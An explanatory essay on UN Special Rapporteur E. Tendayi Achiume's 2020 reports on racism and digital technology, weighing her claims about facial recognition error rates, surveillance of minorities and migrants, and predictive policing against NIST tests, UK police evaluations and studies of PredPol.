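# E. Tendayi Achiume on facial recognition, predictive policing and racialized surveillance

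## Achiume's UN role, her two 2020 reports and the protests of that year

E. Tendayi Achiume is a legal scholar who served as the United Nations Special Rapporteur on racism from 2017 to 2022. In 2020 she published two reports on race and digital technology. She argued that facial recognition, crime-forecasting software and other surveillance tools reproduce and often deepen racial discrimination, and that governments should suspend some of these tools and ban others. At the time she was also a law professor at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), and faculty director of its Promise Institute for Human Rights.

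A Special Rapporteur is an independent expert whom the UN Human Rights Council, a body of 47 member states, appoints to investigate and report on one subject. The Council's independent experts, some of whom cover single countries, are collectively called Special Procedures. They receive no salary, are not UN staff and serve in their individual capacity, according to a note at the foot of the Special Procedures' *Statement on the Protests against Systemic Racism in the United States* (2020). A rapporteur can gather evidence, criticise governments by name and tell them what the law requires, but her findings do not bind states and she cannot enforce them.

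### The two reports

The first report, Achiume's *Racial discrimination and emerging digital technologies* (2020), is dated 18 June, and she presented it to the Human Rights Council on 15 July. The second, Achiume's *Contemporary forms of racism, racial discrimination, xenophobia and related intolerance* (2020), is dated 10 November and went to the UN General Assembly. They are called the June report and the November report below.

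The June report covers networked and predictive technologies, with some emphasis on decisions that algorithms make or help to make. Human rights work on race and the internet had until then focused on online hate and on racist groups that organise through social media. Achiume wanted to address institutions such as employers, hospitals, welfare offices, courts and police forces. At a public conversation on 23 July 2020, she said she wrote the report partly out of "deep frustration" that UN debates on technology dwelt on privacy and free expression and gave little attention to equality. The event's hosts at New York University's Center for Human Rights and Global Justice describe it in the Center's *Nothing is Inevitable!* (2020).

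She left migrants, refugees and stateless people mostly to the November report, which covers border and immigration enforcement. Achiume argues that borders need separate treatment because non-citizens have fewer legal protections against the state than citizens, and because governments keep wide powers over immigration that are not subject to the usual legal constraints. She asks people to read the two reports together and refers them to the earlier one for her explanation of how the discrimination arises.

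For the June report, Achiume drew on expert meetings in Geneva and at UCLA, research by legal centres at Harvard and New York University, interviews with researchers, and responses to a public call for submissions. One of the UCLA meetings, "Mapping the Structural Threats", brought together scholars of race and technology, according to the UCLA Center for Critical Internet Inquiry's *New Report Published on Human Rights, Race, and Tech* (2020). The center convened it jointly with the Promise Institute, Achiume's own institute. She used much the same method for the November report, but also consulted migrants, refugees and stateless people directly. She did not test software for either report.

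As a result, many of her examples come from organisations that campaign on the issue. Her passage on forecasting software in Los Angeles, for instance, cites a submission from the Stop LAPD Spying Coalition. Such a source is a reason to look for other evidence before relying on an example, though not a reason to disbelieve it.

### "Technology is never neutral"

Both reports depend on Achiume's claim, stated in the first, that "technology is never neutral". She argues that a tool reflects the priorities of the people who influence its design and use, as well as the inequalities of the society around it.

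She describes several ways this happens. A machine-learning system finds patterns in past records. If those records leave out some groups or reflect the prejudices of the people who compiled them, the system can reproduce these faults even if none of its rules mention race. Removing race from the inputs does not rule this out, because an innocuous and relevant criterion can act as a proxy for race. Developers also have to choose how to reach their goals, and different choices help and hurt different people. Most of these developers work for a few Silicon Valley companies, where few women or minorities hold senior posts. A product can also be both profitable and discriminatory without anyone intending it to discriminate.

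Her clearest example comes from American health care. Researchers studied an algorithm that a leading health services company used to identify high-risk patients for extra care. Its developers considered it "race-blind" because race was not an input. The algorithm predicted how much each patient would cost and treated cost as a measure of need. If a health system spends less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, this method underestimates how sick the Black patients are. The researchers found that Black patients received lower risk scores than equally sick white patients, which made them less likely to be referred for extra care.

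Developers could fix that fault by predicting illness instead of cost. Achiume accepts that engineering quality matters, but she denies that better modelling will "cure" discrimination, because she sees the problem as mainly political, social and economic. The hospital case gives her some support. Nobody could have found the fault without comparing patients by race, and a "colour-blind" policy, one that avoids explicitly considering race, discourages that comparison. This is why she urges states to collect data broken down by race and ethnicity, which some European Union countries prohibit.

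It is less clear how far the neutrality claim reaches. Few people would dispute that design choices affect different groups unequally. Achiume went further when she presented the June report, telling the Council that technology "typically makes these inequalities worse", as UN News reported in *Independent rights expert says emerging technologies entrenching racism, discrimination*. Eight days later, in the conversation that CHRGJ hosted, she suggested that people should take discriminatory effects as their "baseline assumption" about any new technology. A collection of harmful cases cannot show what technology typically does, because it leaves out the systems that did no harm or that corrected a human prejudice. At the key point in the June report, she is more careful and writes of a "striking capacity" to reproduce and worsen racial inequality, which her examples support.

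The baseline assumption makes more sense as a rule about who has to prove what. Achiume points out that people who suspect software of discrimination face a heavy burden of proof in court, even though its own programmers sometimes cannot explain it. The companies that make the software have few if any legal duties to show that it treats racial groups fairly.

### Purpose or effect

Achiume bases her legal argument on a UN treaty, the International Convention on the Elimination of All Forms of Racial Discrimination. Article 1(1) defines racial discrimination as distinguishing between people, or excluding, restricting or favouring some of them, on grounds of race, colour, descent, or national or ethnic origin, where this has the "purpose or effect" of denying or impairing people's equal enjoyment of human rights in public life. The word "effect" matters most for software, because a government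 cannot answer a complaint under this definition by showing that nobody intended harm or that the program was never given anyone's race.

Achiume sorts the discrimination she describes into three kinds. Direct discrimination means treating people worse explicitly because of race, colour, descent, or national or ethnic origin. Her examples include Myanmar, where radical nationalist Buddhist groups and military actors used Facebook to inflame violence against Muslims, particularly the Rohingya minority. Indirect discrimination occurs when a seemingly neutral rule or system disadvantages a racial or ethnic group, whether or not anyone intended it. Paraguay, for example, offered a digital employment service only in Spanish, which fewer than half of its rural indigenous people speak.

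Her third kind is the racially discriminatory structure, her term for technologies and institutions that together undermine a group's rights across many areas of life. One of her examples is Kenya's biometric identity scheme, Huduma Namba. Kenyans needed it to vote, register a birth, marry, pay tax or receive a property deed, so a minority that could not complete enrolment risked losing access to all of these. This is the most ambitious of her categories and the hardest to check, because it concerns how systems combine and no test of a single program can confirm or refute it. Achiume nonetheless holds that states must tackle structural discrimination as seriously as open racism.

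### From Minneapolis to Geneva

On 25 May 2020 a white police officer in Minneapolis killed George Floyd, an unarmed Black man, by kneeling on his neck for more than eight minutes. Protests spread across the United States and then to many other countries.

On 5 June Achiume issued a statement that 47 other UN Special Procedures experts joined. They described the uprising as a protest against "systemic racism that produces state-sponsored racial violence" and criticised President Donald Trump for threatening further violence in language that recalled the segregationists. They also noted demands to cut police and military budgets and spend the money on health care, education and housing. They did not mention surveillance or any other technology.

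Achiume did not do so either in *The UN Should Establish a Commission of Inquiry on Systemic Racism* (2020), an article she published that month on the legal website Just Security. In it she called for two UN commissions of inquiry, bodies that establish facts, assess them against human rights law and make recommendations. One would examine racism in American law enforcement, and the other would examine the same problem worldwide, with a focus on the legacies of colonialism and the transatlantic slave trade. She argued that American courts and legislatures had never managed to end the abuses, so an outside body should help. Relatives of Floyd, Breonna Taylor, Philando Castile and Michael Brown had also asked for a commission on the United States, along with more than six hundred human rights organisations.

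According to UN Geneva's *Human Rights Council Holds an Urgent Debate*, the Council took up the matter on 17 June in an urgent debate that Burkina Faso had requested for the African states. Achiume spoke by video for herself and several fellow experts. She said the problem in the United States was systemic racism, not isolated misconduct. If the Council failed to set up a commission, she said, it would signal that Black lives did not matter enough for it to act.

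A fuller account, the Universal Rights Group's *Report of the Council's urgent debate* (2020), adds that she told the Council not to rely on the existing Special Procedures, including her own post, because they lacked the capacity to change anything for the millions of people concerned. It also records that she rejected the view of some member states that the Council should keep commissions of inquiry for graver violations, replying that the worldwide uprising was evidence of how grave this violation was.

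Neither account of the speech mentions surveillance. The closest passage is in the Geneva Centre's summary, *Urgent debate on current racially inspired human rights violations* (2020), which reports that Achiume asked states to collect data by race and ethnicity and use it to find disparities in law enforcement and other areas. She makes the same demand about digital technology in the June report.

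### The resolution of 19 June

The first draft of the African states' resolution called for an international investigation of police violence against Black people in the United States. Agence France-Presse reported in the South China Morning Post's *US accuses UN of 'hypocrisy' after it condemns police brutality* that diplomats weakened the draft, first dropping the investigation and later deleting every mention of the United States. The Council adopted the revised text by consensus on 19 June, condemning the police practices that had led to Floyd's death. It asked the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, Michelle Bachelet, to write a report on systemic racism and police violations against people of African descent, with help from the relevant Special Procedures, experts whose capacity Achiume had just called inadequate.

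According to CHRGJ's paraphrase of her remarks on 23 July, Achiume said that European states and Australia had worked to weaken the draft and had blocked a commission on the United States on the grounds that the United States is a liberal democracy. *Urgent debate and resolution on racism and police brutality*, an account by the Sexual Rights Initiative, a campaign group, also holds the European Union and other Western delegations responsible, and cites diplomatic pressure from Washington.

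Australia's stated reason closely matches her version. It said it had confidence in American justice because the United States was "an open liberal democracy governed by the rule of law". The quotation is secondhand, from *Australia criticized for obstructing UN motion on probing US racism*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times that relays a report from *The Australian*. The Australian government's own speech in the debate, DFAT's *Australian Statement* (2020), is at least consistent with that reason. In it, Australia deplored Floyd's death and supported the steps the United States had recently taken against racism and police brutality.

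According to the Universal Rights Group, Croatia, speaking for the European Union, told the Human Rights Council that racist violence occurs in every region, including the EU, and called for a collective global response. Other speakers said outright that no country should be singled out. The United States had left the Council two years earlier and did not take part, but its ambassador in Geneva, Andrew Bremberg, made a similar argument in comments for New Hampshire Public Radio's *George Floyd's Brother To U.N. Human Rights Council* (2020). "We are not above scrutiny," he wrote, but a resolution that named countries should include the many others where racism is a problem. The African states said they had scaled back their request to win consensus.

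Not all of these objections count against what Achiume had asked for. The appeal to American courts and the complaint about singling out one country are arguments against a commission on the United States. Achiume had proposed a worldwide commission, which would have met the complaint about singling out one country. The Council created neither commission. The remaining objection was a reluctance to use a commission at all. PBS's *U.N. rights body to report on racism after Floyd killing* (2020), an Associated Press report, calls a commission the Council's "most intrusive form of scrutiny".

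Achiume was harsher a year later in a law review essay, *Transnational Racial (In)justice in Liberal Democratic Empire* (2021), where she wrote that liberal powers had suppressed the issue through means ranging from "naked geopolitical bullying" to bureaucratic obstruction. In 2021 the Council did create a panel of independent experts on racism in law enforcement. Western governments again removed a reference to investigating the United States, according to Human Rights Watch (2021).

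### Where technology came in

The June report is dated 18 June, the second day of the urgent debate. According to a note on its first page, Achiume submitted it after the deadline so that it could include the most recent information. It mentions the coronavirus pandemic but not Floyd or the protests. Consultation on the report had begun by December 2019, about five months before Floyd was killed, so the report cannot have started as a response to his killing.

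Achiume drew the link in speeches and interviews. Presenting the report on 15 July, she told the Council that the deaths of Floyd and countless others had set off a "transnational uprising against systemic racism in law enforcement". She said the human rights response had to include "greater scrutiny of how the design and use of digital technologies" further entrenched that racism. UN News published this passage. In the same speech, she warned that the type of technology being used against the pandemic had previously excluded minorities from their rights, and said that some technologies would have to be banned outright.

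No algorithm figures in the accounts of Floyd's death that the Council heard, so Achiume's argument connects to it only through police records. His brother Philonise said in the debate that it began with an accusation over a counterfeit $20 bill. If officers watch and stop Black people more than others, their records will show it, and software that learns from those records will direct police attention to Black people again. Achiume had made that case in the June report with American examples, but without mentioning the protests. She again left out Floyd and the uprising in the November report. Reluctance to criticise the US government is unlikely to be the reason, since she attributes a "racist, xenophobic and ethnonationalist vision of immigration" to the Trump administration by name.

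## Facial recognition and the surveillance of minorities and migrants

Achiume's examples of surveillance describe two different harms, which she does not always distinguish. In some examples, facial recognition software makes more mistakes about some racial groups than others. In other examples, the technology may work as its owner intends, but the owner uses it to target an ethnic group or migrants. Better engineering can reduce the mistakes, but it does not help people whom a government has singled out, and it may make their position worse.

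### How a face search works

The software finds the face in a photograph, and a neural network converts the face into a list of numbers that relate to the person's identity. The software compares two photographs by computing a similarity score from their lists. The operator chooses a threshold, and the software reports a match whenever the score reaches it.

A facial recognition system can make two kinds of error. A false match links photographs of two different people, and a missed match fails to link two photographs of the same person. Raising the threshold, the similarity score required for a match, produces fewer false matches but more missed ones. Nearly all operators apply one threshold to everybody, so error rates can differ by race without any rule about race. *FRTE Demographics*, a page on which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tracks such differences,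 explains that an algorithm may give higher scores to pairs of strangers from one group than to pairs from another. More pairs from the first group then pass the common threshold and are falsely matched. One possible cause is that the developer trained the algorithm on too few faces from that group.

The consequences of an error depend on the task. At an airport gate, the software may only have to compare a traveller with their passport photograph. A missed match delays an honest traveller, and a false match lets an impostor through. In a police search, the software compares an unknown face with a database, and a false match can put the wrong person under suspicion.

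Even a small error rate can produce many false matches in a large database. If police compared an image with 100,000 photographs, none of which showed the person they wanted, a false-match rate of 1 in 10,000 would produce 10 false matches. If a database of the same size were made up of a group with a rate 10 times higher, the search would produce 100 false matches. At a rate 100 times higher, it would produce 1,000. Real results may differ because some search algorithms do not work as a series of separate comparisons.

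Police can also search without a threshold and ask for a set number of results, such as the 50 most similar faces. If the wanted person is not in the database, all 50 are wrong, and the outcome depends on the officer who looks through them.

### The test behind Achiume's figures

In the June report, Achiume relies on a NIST test of 189 algorithms from 99 developers, quoting a summary in Scientific American. According to that summary, many of the algorithms were 10 to 100 times more likely to misidentify a Black or East Asian face than a white one. In database searches, most of them picked the wrong image significantly more often for Black women than for other groups.

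*Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, NIST's own report by Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019), confirms that error rates differed between groups by factors of 10 to 100, but only for false matches. The test used 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people, all from US government files. Rates of missed matches usually differed by a factor of less than three, and in American mugshots Black faces had the lowest rate. The highest false-match rates in the mugshots were for American Indians, whom the passage Achiume quotes does not mention.

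The algorithms also differed greatly. Several from China had low false-match rates on East Asian faces, sometimes lower than on white ones. Grother and colleagues did not investigate causes, but they thought this pattern might reflect the faces developers had used for training. If so, it supports Achiume's argument that a tool reflects its makers' circumstances, perhaps better than the headline figure does.

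Some developers submitted search algorithms whose false-match rates showed no detectable difference between groups. In its announcement, reproduced by Price (2019) in *New NIST Study Evaluates Effects of Race, Age, Sex on Face Recognition*, NIST adds that the most equitable search algorithms were also among the most accurate. It confirms the higher false-match rate for African American women in many database searches, measured on 1.6 million mugshots.

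This makes one claim in the November report hard to accept as it stands. Achiume writes that "even the best algorithms" misrecognise Black women twenty times more often than white men, citing a 2020 report by Tamir Israel on facial recognition at borders. The figure may be right for some leading algorithms that confirm identities, but NIST had already found excellent search algorithms with no measurable gap. Achiume also does not specify which kind of error she means. In that passage she is concerned with travellers whom automated passport gates shut out. This happens when a gate misses a match, and the gaps for missed matches were much smaller. Another NIST result would have supported her better, since it showed that missed matches in lower-quality photographs from border crossings were generally more common for people born in Africa and the Caribbean.

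### How far better software helps

The Security Industry Association, a trade body, responds to such figures in *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics*. It argues that bias cannot be inherent in the technology if six suppliers have search algorithms with no detectable differences between demographic groups. This is a sound answer to the claim that facial recognition must be racially unequal.

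A second industry argument is weaker, because a false-match rate that sounds negligible can still be far too high for searching a large database. The Security Industry Association (2020) pointed out that only four of 116 algorithms had a false-match rate above 1% for any demographic group on mugshots. But a rate of 1%, the worst in the invented example above, gives 1,000 false matches in 100,000 comparisons.

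The newest NIST results do not settle the matter in the industry's favor either. In August 2026, *NIST 1:N results show face recognition accuracy race is tightening* (Singal, 2026) reported that the accuracy gaps between vendors were narrowing in database searches. Accuracy can still differ widely between racial groups when vendors perform similarly. A month later, *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* (Singal, 2026) described the differences between groups as persistent when systems confirm one person's identity.

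It also matters which algorithm an agency runs and what settings it uses. The best-documented case is that of the British police, who search about 19 million custody photographs in the Police National Database around 25,000 times a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of an independent test. That test, the National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), used photographs of 401 volunteers and a database of about 180,000 images. For all but the last row below, the testers searched for volunteers who were not in the database, so anyone the software returned was a false match. For the last row, they searched for volunteers who were in it.

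| | Threshold 0.9 | Threshold 0.8 | Threshold 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| White men: searches with a false match | 0% | 0% | 8.4% |
| White women | 0% | 0.1% | 14.9% |
| Asian men | 0% | 5.3% | 38.6% |
| Asian women | 0% | 3.0% | 48.0% |
| Black men | 0% | 0.4% | 26.8% |
| Black women | 0% | 9.9% | 71.6% |
| All groups: searches that found the right person | 91.9% | 99.0% | 99.8% |

The cohort had only 60 Black women, so the 9.9% is a rough estimate, but the difference from Black men is statistically significant. The strictest setting produces no false matches but misses about one in twelve people who are in the database. The Home Office says the police setting finds over 99% of these people. In the laboratory's figures, the share found is that high only at thresholds of about 0.8 or below, where the racial differences are large.

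Wilding and Boffey reported in December 2025 that UK police forces had successfully lobbied to keep using a facial recognition system they knew to be biased, after complaining that a more accurate version gave them fewer potential suspects (*UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*). The police were running version 5.5 of the software when 5.9 was current. Its maker, Cognitec, told Biometric Update that later versions had significantly reduced the bias (*UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*).

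The Home Office has since bought a replacement, and its test results are the strongest evidence for the industry's side. In the National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025), the new algorithm found every volunteer and made no false matches for any group, across a range of thresholds. However, most of the photographs were of good quality and showed the whole face in focus, whereas police often search with images from CCTV, dashcams and doorbells. When the testers set the threshold well above the ideal range, the algorithm missed Black volunteers more often than white or Asian ones.

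The threshold setting also matters in live facial recognition, which scans the faces of passers-by and compares them with a watchlist. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) found no statistically significant racial difference at a threshold of 55, which some police deployments have used. This is weak evidence of equality, because only three volunteers, none of them white, triggered a false alert at that threshold, even with a watchlist of 180,000 images. At a threshold of 50 and a watchlist of 18,000, the laboratory judged the system "not equitable".

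The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces British data protection law, learned late of the bias in the police database software. In its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), the ICO said it was disappointing that nobody had told it earlier, despite its regular contact with the Home Office and police bodies. The APCC, the association of Britain's elected police and crime commissioners, concluded that police had deployed the technology without adequate safeguards. Achiume had complained in 2020 that people who suspect an algorithm of discrimination struggle to prove it, and in this case even the regulator did not have the evidence.

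### From a false match to an arrest

A false match harms someone only if people act on it. Under British police rules, a match counts as intelligence, not evidence. A trained operator and an investigator must both look at the faces, and the investigator must seek other evidence. The Home Office presented these checks as its main protection against the bias.

Inspectors have since found gaps in them. In November 2026 the police inspectorate for England and Wales reported that some investigators did not know that a match was not evidence, and that in a small number of cases officers had relied too heavily on matches. It also found that the algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026) relays these findings from The Guardian. In New York, police ran about a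 third of some 26,000 face searches without a supervisor's check, according to CaraComp's *Biometrics* (2026), an article by a company that sells face comparison software.

In the United States, such failures have led to the arrest of innocent people. Detroit police arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, in January 2020 after a search wrongly matched his driving licence photograph to a shoplifter on a shop's video. The case became public on 24 June, six days after the date of Achiume's June report. In 2023 the same force arrested Porcha Woodruff, a Black woman who was eight months pregnant, for a carjacking she had not committed. These cases confirm a danger that Achiume, in 2020, could only infer from error rates. They are not enough to calculate the rate of wrongful arrests, which would require knowing how many searches led to an arrest and how many of those arrests were mistaken.

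Immigration authorities also use facial recognition on a large scale. Face checks at US ports of entry worked more than 99% of the time on average, according to a Homeland Security report summarised in ExecutiveGov's *Report Details Accuracy, Reliability of DHS Facial Recognition Tech*. Such an average can hide a much lower success rate for a small group.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, considers police use of face recognition too dangerous whether or not the software is fully accurate (Guariglia, 2025, *Police Use of Face Recognition Continues to Wrack Up Real-World Harms*).

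### When the software works as intended

A calculation in the British test helps to explain that position. The National Physical Laboratory calculated who would appear as the top false match, at a threshold of 0.7, if police used the same algorithm to search for different mixes of people. Black men would make up 5% of the false matches if the people searched for resembled the national population, and 16% if they resembled the people whom police arrest. The rise is partly because most people arrested are men, but the share of white men rises less steeply, from 16% to 29%. The laboratory concluded that the choice of whom to search for can matter more than the bias in the software.

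China's surveillance of the Uighurs, a mostly Muslim minority, is the extreme case. Achiume cites reports that the state uses cameras and facial recognition to look "exclusively for Uighurs based on their appearance" and record their movements. The authorities also collect Uighurs' DNA and iris scans, and police scan their phones at checkpoints. The Chinese government denies persecuting Uighurs. It describes its measures in Xinjiang, the region where most of them live, as a response to terrorism and religious extremism, and calls the camps there vocational training centres.

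Achiume's objection would hold even if a system like this had a genuine security aim, because it selects people by ethnicity and not by anything they have done. Greater accuracy would not answer the objection either. It would make the discrimination more complete, because a Uighur whom the cameras fail to recognise escapes an entry in the record.

Her examples from the border are less stark, and several involve both harms at once. Aid agencies in Jordan have required refugees to scan their irises in exchange for food. According to a submission from Amnesty International, people in Rohingya camps in Bangladesh were denied rations because the technology failed. A more reliable scanner would prevent those denials, but people who need the food still could not realistically refuse the scan, which Achiume calls implicit coercion.

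The German phone searches raise a similar problem. Asylum seekers without a valid passport must hand over their phones and other devices so that the migration office can use the data to check their identity or nationality. Officials successfully read 21,505 phones in 2018 and 2019, and about 118 of them (0.55%) indicated a contradiction with what the applicant had said. These figures, given in the November report, come from the Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte, a German civil liberties organisation that opposes the practice.

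The 0.55% measures how often the searches produced grounds for doubt, and by that measure they achieved very little for such a deep intrusion. It does not show that the other 99.45% of applicants had told the truth, because most of the reports were inconclusive or contained too little data to use. A defender could reply that a phone can also confirm an honest applicant's story, which the 0.55% does not count. But a tool that found more contradictions would still search the private data of people whom nobody suspected of lying, and Germany imposed the measure only on asylum seekers.

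Achiume describes iBorderCtrl, a lie detector that the European Union funded through its Horizon 2020 research programme, as a facial recognition system that looks for anomalies in travellers' faces while they answer questions. This label is wrong, because the software tries to infer a state of mind, not to identify anyone. Grother and colleagues warn against confusing such classification with recognition, so NIST's error rates do not apply to it. Achiume's stronger objection is that the science behind the system is dubious. If faces do not reliably reveal lies, engineers cannot make it accurate. The EU piloted it in Greece, Hungary and Latvia, and according to a submission she cites, it failed a test at the Serbian-Hungarian border in 2019. It was meant for non-EU nationals, who would have been harmed by its mistakes.

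The United States was building a network of 55 towers with cameras, radar, and heat and motion sensors along the Mexican border. The towers also monitor the reservation of the Tohono O'odham Nation, an Indigenous people. Achiume writes that migrant deaths in the Arizona desert "have more than doubled since these new technologies have been introduced", and cites a 2019 article by Samuel Norton Chambers and colleagues in the *Journal of Borderlands Studies*.

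In that article, Chambers and colleagues modelled how much energy it takes to cross different parts of the desert, and compared the results with the positions of surveillance equipment and the places where human remains had been found. The three were correlated, which supports Achiume's claim that surveillance pushes migrants onto harsher routes. The correlation is weaker evidence that the technology caused deaths to double, because the number of deaths also depends on how many people cross, the weather and other enforcement. The November report says elsewhere that the research concerned an earlier surveillance system, which the 55 towers were to replace. The study therefore gives good reason to fear that the new towers will lead to deaths, but it could not show that they had. If surveillance does push migrants onto harsher routes, sensors that missed fewer people would add to the danger,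 because migrants would have to go further into the desert to avoid them.

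## Predictive policing, gang databases and immigration risk scores

Predictive policing affects whom the police look for, a choice they have already made when they begin a facial recognition search. Police use past crime data and other information to forecast where crimes will happen or who will commit them. They use these forecasts to decide where to patrol and whom to stop, visit or watch. Achiume's main objection is to the data behind the forecasts.

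### Forecasting places and forecasting people

Place-based systems produce a map. The best known was PredPol, which grew out of a collaboration between the Los Angeles police and UCLA, according to *What Works in American Policing*, an overview by the R Street Institute, an American free-market think tank. PredPol used the type, location and time of past crimes, but not race, to mark boxes of 500 by 500 feet that officers were supposed to patrol during their shift.

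Its model came from earthquake research. An earthquake makes aftershocks nearby more likely, and the model assumes that a crime likewise raises the risk of further crime in the same place for a while. Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018), in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, give the expected rate of crime in box n at time t as:

λₙ(t) = μₙ + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ))

Here μₙ is the box's background rate, and the sum adds a term for each past crime in the box, which occurred at time tᵢ. In the model, each crime triggers θ further crimes on average, and ω controls how fast the added risk fades. Every offence recorded for a box therefore raises its forecast.

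Person-based systems produce a list of names, usually with scores. Chicago's Strategic Subject List, for instance, scored residents from 0 to 500 on how likely they were to be involved in violence, as a shooter or a victim. Police visited some of the people it flagged and warned them.

### Why police records can mislead a forecast

Police record a crime only if somebody reports it or an officer discovers it, and officers discover more crime where they spend more time. Achiume therefore calls the Los Angeles crime data "both the product and the cause of heightened surveillance" in Black and Latino communities. She concludes that predictive policing "reiterates and exacerbates" existing bias.

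An example shows how those two verbs differ. Suppose districts A and B have the same amount of crime, but police have recorded 60 offences in A and 40 in B. Each day, one patrol visits one district and finds one offence there.

| | Recorded in A | Recorded in B | A's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| After 100 days, if the patrol always goes where records are higher | 160 | 40 | 80% |
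| After 100 days, if patrol days are split 60 to 40 | 120 | 80 | 60% |

If the patrol always goes to the place with the higher number, it never visits B, and A looks four times as bad in the records. If police divide their days in proportion to the records, the bias does not grow, but the new data never correct it.

In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) proved similar results for a random version, in which the probability that police visit a district equals its share of the records. When crime rates are equal, the long-run split of patrols depends on the starting records and on luck. When the rates differ slightly, all the patrols eventually go to the district with the higher rate. This happens, for example, if an officer finds an offence on 10% of visits to one district and 11% of visits to the other.

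That result assumes the software learns only from what officers discover. Residents also report crimes to the police, wherever patrols are. In the 10% and 11% case, a fair division would give the first district 47.6% of patrols. If residents' reports reflect true crime and carry the same weight as officers' discoveries, the formula of Ensign and colleagues gives the district 46.4%, close to its fair share. If reports carry only a tenth of the weight, the district gets 37.6%. The strength of the feedback loop therefore depends heavily on which crimes police feed into the software.

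Drug offences are a bad choice for predictive policing, because few people report them and police find them by looking. In a 2016 study of Oakland, California, Kristian Lum and William Isaac ran a predictive policing algorithm published by PredPol's developers on the city's drug-crime records. It would have sent officers almost exclusively to poorer, minority neighbourhoods, although estimates from health surveys suggested that drug use was spread much more widely across the city. Lum summarises the study in *Predictive Policing Reinforces Police Bias*, a post by the Human Rights Data Analysis Group.

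PredPol's chief executive, Brian MacDonald, replied that the company did not predict drug crimes, because officers can enforce drug laws selectively (Mic's *Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows*). But The Markup (2021), an American news outlet that investigates technology, found nearly 9,600 PredPol predictions of drug-related offences in Piscataway, New Jersey.

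In HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, Lum and Isaac explain that they chose drug crime because surveys offer an independent measure of it, and add that residents' reports can be uneven too. According to The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (2023), American victims report fewer than half of violent and property crimes, and a 2012 government study found that Black, Latino and poorer victims were more likely to report than white and richer ones. This difference in reporting could tilt a forecast towards minority neighbourhoods without any bias among officers, though it would also mean that people there were asking for the police.

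### PredPol in Los Angeles and elsewhere

Achiume's main American example is the Los Angeles Police Department (LAPD), which used PredPol to examine ten years of crime data and forecast crime over the next 12 hours. Her claim that this worsened bias has been tested directly once, in a randomised trial in three LAPD divisions between November 2011 and January 2013. Brantingham and colleagues, who reported the trial's results on arrests, included founders of PredPol.

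Each day, officers received a map with 20 boxes to patrol when they had time. The boxes came from either the software or a police analyst, selected at random each day, and the officers did not know which. The patrols targeted burglary, car theft and theft from cars, which victims usually report. The racial make-up of the people arrested did not differ significantly between software days and analyst days, either across the divisions or inside the boxes.

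Arrests inside the boxes did roughly double on software days, for example from 102 to 208 in Southwest division. Brantingham and colleagues attribute this to the software's choosing places with more crime, and arrests per reported crime were indeed no higher. Still, arrests of Black people in the Southwest boxes rose from 71 to 158. Across the whole division, arrests of Black people were slightly lower on software days, at 1,818 against 1,887, so the software seems to have moved arrests rather than added to them, which matters to people who live where the boxes often fall.

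The trial is good evidence that PredPol did not make arrests more racially skewed than the practice it replaced, but it provides little evidence about whether that practice was fair. Both the software and the analysts relied on police information, so a bias they shared would not have appeared as a difference between them. Software days and analyst days also alternated in the same divisions, so the trial was poorly suited to detecting a feedback loop that builds up over months. It also did not count stops and searches that ended without an arrest. Brantingham and colleagues say that "pessimism may be warranted" if police feed such software data on arrests or discretionary crimes. On this evidence, it remains plausible that PredPol "reiterates" bias in Los Angeles, but unproven that it "exacerbates" it.

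Later journalism supports the more cautious wording. The Markup analysed 5.9 million predictions that PredPol had left on an unsecured server, covering 38 American cities and counties. In 20 of the 38, most white residents lived in areas that the software targeted less than the median area or not at all. The same was true of Black residents in only four places and of Latino residents in seven. Ten places did not fit the pattern, partly because predictions there fell on car parks and main roads.

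These figures show who would have seen more police if officers had followed the map, but not whether the map was wrong about crime, because nobody has an independent count of burglaries by neighbourhood. MacDonald defended the targeting on this ground. A study led by one of PredPol's founders found that the algorithm would have given Latino areas of Indianapolis two to four times as much patrol as white ones, and proposed an adjustment. MacDonald told The Markup that the company rejected it because it would "reduce the protection provided to vulnerable neighborhoods with the highest victimization rates".

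That defence works only if the predictions were useful. In Plainfield, New Jersey, The Markup checked 23,631 predictions from 2018 and found that fewer than 100 matched a reported crime of the predicted type. The test was harsh because the software issued about 80 predictions a day in a town that never recorded more than 22 crimes in a day, so even perfect foresight would have left most of them unfulfilled. But an officer who followed the predictions would almost always have made an unnecessary trip, and unnecessary police attention does harm. Plainfield's police said they never used the predictions to direct patrols. If so, the software cannot have caused a feedback loop there, because a loop would occur only if officers acted on the predictions.

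The LAPD stopped using PredPol in April 2020, two months before Achiume's June report. BuzzFeed News reported that the police chief, Michel Moore, attributed the decision to the city's finances during the pandemic, not to activists' objections. The company behind PredPol renamed itself Geolitica in 2021, and Wired reported in 2023 that it would close at the end of that year. Another police technology company, SoundThinking, hired Geolitica's engineers and took over its customers, but told The Markup that it had not bought the crime-prediction code.

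### The current case for forecasting

Police forces argue that they have too few officers to patrol everywhere and that crime clusters in a few places. Atlanta's police, for example, reported that crime fell by 8% and 9% in two zones that tried PredPol in 2013 while rising in zones without it, and they expanded the software to the whole city. Brantingham and colleagues ask whether police would be negligent if they ignored an accurate forecast for fear of bias.

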